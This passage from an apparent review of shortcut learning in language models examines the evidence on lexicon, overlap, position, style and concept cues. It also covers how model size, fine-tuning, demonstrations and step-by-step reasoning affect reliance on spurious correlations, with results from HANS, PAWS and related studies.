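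Every input contains words, so a lexicon shortcut is possible in any task. An overlap shortcut requires two texts, so it is possible in reasoning tasks such as answering a question from several passages, but not in continuing a number sequence. The "no" for text classification applies only to single texts. Deciding whether two questions mean the same thing is also classification, and overlap is a strong cue there.

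A position shortcut is easiest to define when the answer appears in the input, as a span of a passage or an option in a list. A review's rating has no position in the text, but a model could still learn to rely on the opening sentence if most reviewers gave their verdict there. This may be why Song and colleagues chose "likely" rather than "no".

A model can learn a style or concept shortcut only if the texts vary in style or subject and that variation correlates with the answer. Collections of reviews easily meet both conditions. Maths problems written in uniform textbook English give a model little chance to learn a style shortcut, though their subjects may vary.

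### How strong the evidence is

For the five main types, the table has 13 cells marked "studied" and 13 marked "likely". Five of the "studied" cells have weak evidence. For position and style in NLI, Song and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who used padded sentences and biblical English but did not link either cue to a label. For position in reasoning, they cite work on how models neglect the middle of long inputs. For words in question answering and reasoning, they cite Pacchiardi and colleagues, who called their evidence inconclusive about whether models use the words. Five of the eight better-supported cells are in text classification and NLI.

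The survey covers only in-context learning, so it also omits most findings from fine-tuning studies. For instance, Shinoda and colleagues trained models on English exam questions, and the models learned to choose options containing "and", which is good evidence of a lexicon shortcut in question answering.

The "likely" for concept shortcuts in question answering needs correcting. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found their largest effect on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, but Song and colleagues cite them only under text classification. Song and colleagues may have counted BoolQ as classification because each answer is one of two labels. The evidence comes from one small model, DistilBERT.

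Sun and colleagues' results on gender and occupation showed that concept cues appear in NLI too. GPT-5.1 already had this association and did not learn it from the task's examples.

### Information extraction, reasoning and cloze tasks

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar association in information extraction. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracted patients' drug use from clinical notes, with no demonstrations in the prompt. Among notes with no drug use, the model wrongly reported some in 66.2% of those positive for alcohol and 28.8% of those negative for it. For smoking, the figures were 61.1% and 29.8%. The positive and negative notes may also differ in other ways that explain part of the gap.

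Three demonstrations cut the error rate to 48.3% in the alcohol-positive notes and to 11.7% in the alcohol-negative notes, so the gap between the two groups barely changed (from 37.4 to 36.6 points). The study concludes from the drop in the alcohol-positive notes that demonstrations reduce the problem, but they seem to have made the model more cautious about reporting drug use in general, without making it ignore the alcohol.

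Names are a common lexicon cue in relation extraction. In Song and colleagues' example, a model that associates Bill Gates with founding Microsoft may extract "founder" from a sentence that only describes Gates going to a Microsoft building. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (2025) introduces a benchmark that replaces the names so that they no longer predict the relation. The paper also checks that the new sentences read naturally, because an earlier benchmark had swapped names without regard to meaning.

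A model can learn a related rule from its prompt. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) gives an illustrative example, not a measured result, in which a model takes the presence of two technical terms as a sign that the sentence compares them. The model then reports a comparison where there is none.

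For reasoning, the clearest test of a planted word is the tool-use experiment, where a tag from factual questions led a model to run needless searches on maths problems. The experiment measured the searches but not the answers. Other cues in reasoning tasks tend to fall outside the five types. For example, the number of rules in Vompa and Tammet's logic problems correlated with the answer. Adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers reduced the correlation from 0.277 to 0.019.

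Cloze is the only column with no study cited for any of the five types. Song and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at filling in words when a text has a rare style. Such a drop would show that the style was difficult, but not that a model had linked it to an answer. The closest evidence comes from Shaib and colleagues. Their prompts stopped just before a missing name, and the cue was a sentence pattern.

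The table also has no column for grading other models' answers, which is the subject of most recent work on style.

### Model size after fine-tuning

Published accounts disagree about whether larger models rely less on shortcuts. Du and colleagues report that they do after fine-tuning. Song and colleagues report that larger models rely on them more during in-context learning, based partly on results from Yuan and colleagues. Zhou, Tang and colleagues found that larger size did not ensure robustness.

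The best evidence that model size helps comes from work on word overlap in NLI. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned BERT models of six sizes on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. The four smallest models, with 4 to 42 million parameters, scored 50% or 51%. BERT-base (110 million) scored 54% and BERT-large (340 million) scored 72%, so size helped only past a threshold.

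Parameter count doesn't fully explain these scores. ALBERT-base scored 67% with just 11 million parameters, which it reuses in every layer. BERT-base itself averaged 69% when the researchers used their own training program instead of a standard one, a gain almost as large as that from tripling the model's size.

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) extended the comparison to other tasks. It measured how much more accurate a model is on examples where overlap points to the right answer than on examples where it points to the wrong one. A large gap suggests that the model relies on overlap. The table gives the gap in points for the base and then the large version of each model, after one and six passes through the training data.

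| Task and model | One pass | Six passes |
|---|---|---|
| NLI (HANS, lexical overlap), BERT | 93.7 → 63.5 | 18.5 → 14.6 |
| NLI (HANS, lexical overlap), RoBERTa | 89.7 → 18.4 | 21.2 → 4.2 |
| Same meaning or not (PAWS), RoBERTa | 84.4 → 76.0 | 68.2 → 70.9 |
| Same meaning or not (PAWS), ELECTRA | 71.8 → 74.5 | 54.4 → 51.7 |
| Can the passage answer the question? ELECTRA | 37.1 → 18.1 | 35.9 → 18.8 |

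Larger models did better on NLI and on the question-answering test, but on PAWS the larger version did slightly worse in two of four comparisons. These results don't fully support Bandel and colleagues' conclusion that larger models do consistently better across tasks. The best model on PAWS got only 42% of the misleading pairs right.

A model's accuracy gap between entailed and non-entailed items can shrink with little improvement in its average accuracy. Between one pass and six, BERT-base's accuracy on non-entailed HANS items rose from 3.6% to 43.5%, but its accuracy on entailed items fell from 97.3% to 62.0%, so its average rose only from 50% to 53%. It had largely stopped following the overlap rule without learning what to do instead. RoBERTa-large averaged 96% after six passes.

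Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning from rare examples. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts words) was 33% lower than RoBERTa-base's on improbable sentences, but only 8% lower on probable ones. In MultiNLI, the relevant rare examples are the few hundred pairs that break the overlap rule. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer fine-tuning stopped helping when the training data lacked such pairs.

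Model size helps less with other cues. In the planted-cue experiments of Zhou, Tang and colleagues, the three Llama models lost less performance than BERT in 33 of 36 comparisons, but they differ from BERT in design and pretraining as well as size. The two Llama 2 models allow a cleaner comparison, in which the 13-billion-parameter version lost more than the 7-billion version in eight of twelve tests, less in three, and about the same in one.

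Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share their fine-tuning data. All three learned accidental links from that data, such as using a certain format for maths solutions when the question came with a character's backstory. The smallest version did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

### Model size with a prompt

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer without step-by-step reasoning, whether or not the prompt has demonstrations. Their HANS results are more mixed when scored with Bandel and colleagues' measure. The table shows accuracy on entailed items minus accuracy on non-entailed items, averaged over the three HANS rules. A value near 100 is consistent with a model that follows the rules, and a negative value means the model leans towards non-entailment.

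| Model | Plain prompt | Demonstrations | Step-by-step reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33 | 3 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 82 | 68 | −2 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 | 97 | 25 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 | not tested | −22 | not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 43 | not tested | −2 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 6 | 11 | 10 |

With demonstrations, the gap for Llama 2 grows steadily with model size, as Yuan and colleagues say. With a plain prompt, the middle-sized model has by far the largest gap and the largest model has the smallest. Llama 3 fits their conclusion better, since its larger version has the larger gap. Llama 2 7B's gap of 3 doesn't indicate skill, because the model got only 40% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs right with the same prompt.

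### Whether the training setting explains the conflict

The difference between fine-tuning and prompting explains part of the disagreement. In the NLI experiments, larger models did better after fine-tuning on data with a few hundred exceptions to the overlap rule, but larger Llama 2 models did worse when the prompt had three demonstrations. Song and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning a new rule from demonstrations, which makes them more vulnerable if the rule is a shortcut. The same ability to learn from few examples could help them learn from the exceptions during fine-tuning.

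Three random MultiNLI pairs can hardly teach an overlap rule, so they probably brought out one that the models had already learned. The choice of demonstrations also matters. In Yuan and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average gap on HANS was 4 points with a plain prompt, 70 with MultiNLI demonstrations, and 23 with demonstrations from the shortcut tests themselves.

Fine-tuning can increase reliance on overlap. Du and colleagues describe an experiment in which RoBERTa-large was robust to the overlap rule when it answered from a prompt alone, but came to rely on the rule as it was fine-tuned on more labelled examples. They also cite a comparison in which prompted GPT-3 usually did better on HANS and PAWS than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, but still did much worse on HANS items that break the overlap rule than on those that follow it.

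The effect of model size depends on the task, as the PAWS results show, and on the cue, as well as on the setting. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how strongly models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters favour words that have just appeared in the prompt. The largest models were four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary words. The experiment measured copying rather than label prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

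The fine-tuning method also matters. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from judgements of which answers are good. Raising the spurious correlation from 10% to 90% often made the models perform worse, and no method did best on every task.

### Step-by-step prompting

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that asking for step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. In their best example, GPT-4's accuracy on pairs with an added negation clause rose from 54.3% with a plain prompt to 67.3% with worked examples of the reasoning. The loss caused by the clause fell from 31 points to 16.

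GPT-4 was not typical. The table gives the average loss in points for all eight main models, calculated from Yuan and colleagues' results.

| Edit | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation clause | 12.4 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 11.9 |
| Padding | 8.9 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Biblical English | 6.9 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |

Without demonstrations, reasoning raised average accuracy from 45% to 51% on the pairs with a negation clause, but also from 58% to 63% on the original pairs. It mostly made the weaker models better at NLI in general and did little to protect them against the added text. The table shows a clear benefit only for negation with demonstrations in the prompt, where the accuracy loss fell from 16.1 to 11.9 points.

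On HANS, reasoning eliminated the average gap for Llama 2 13B but left it almost unchanged for the 70B version.

### Models trained to reason

Newer models that reason at length before answering also show mixed results. In Sun and colleagues' tests, for example, extended reasoning helped GPT-5.1 a lot on items with three cues but hardly at all on items with five.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from data that included spurious features. When the prompt contained no examples, longer reasoning worsened the predictions of DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and every Claude model. The predictions of o3 and o4-mini became only marginally worse, while those of Qwen3-32B improved. As they reasoned, some models moved from sensible assumptions to relying on the spurious features.

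Adding a few solved examples made all the models more accurate, however long they reasoned. Such examples had pushed Llama 2 70B towards the overlap rule, but here they probably helped by showing which features went with the grades.

The relationship between reasoning length and accuracy also depends on whether the experimenters or the models set the length. On logic puzzles in the same study, most models did better when the experimenters made them reason for longer. When the models set the length themselves, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy for all nine. This may be because a model that is failing to solve a puzzle is likely to keep reasoning.

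*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared larger and smaller models that answer questions about images. The larger model did better in 74.8% of comparisons. The study then had both models reason step by step on 375 cases in which the smaller one had done better. The larger model overtook the smaller one in 101 of these cases, but the smaller one kept a clear lead in 96. The study suggests that larger models may sometimes do worse because they are more likely to choose plausible wrong options. It lists weaker perception on some tasks and the make-up of the training data as other possible causes.
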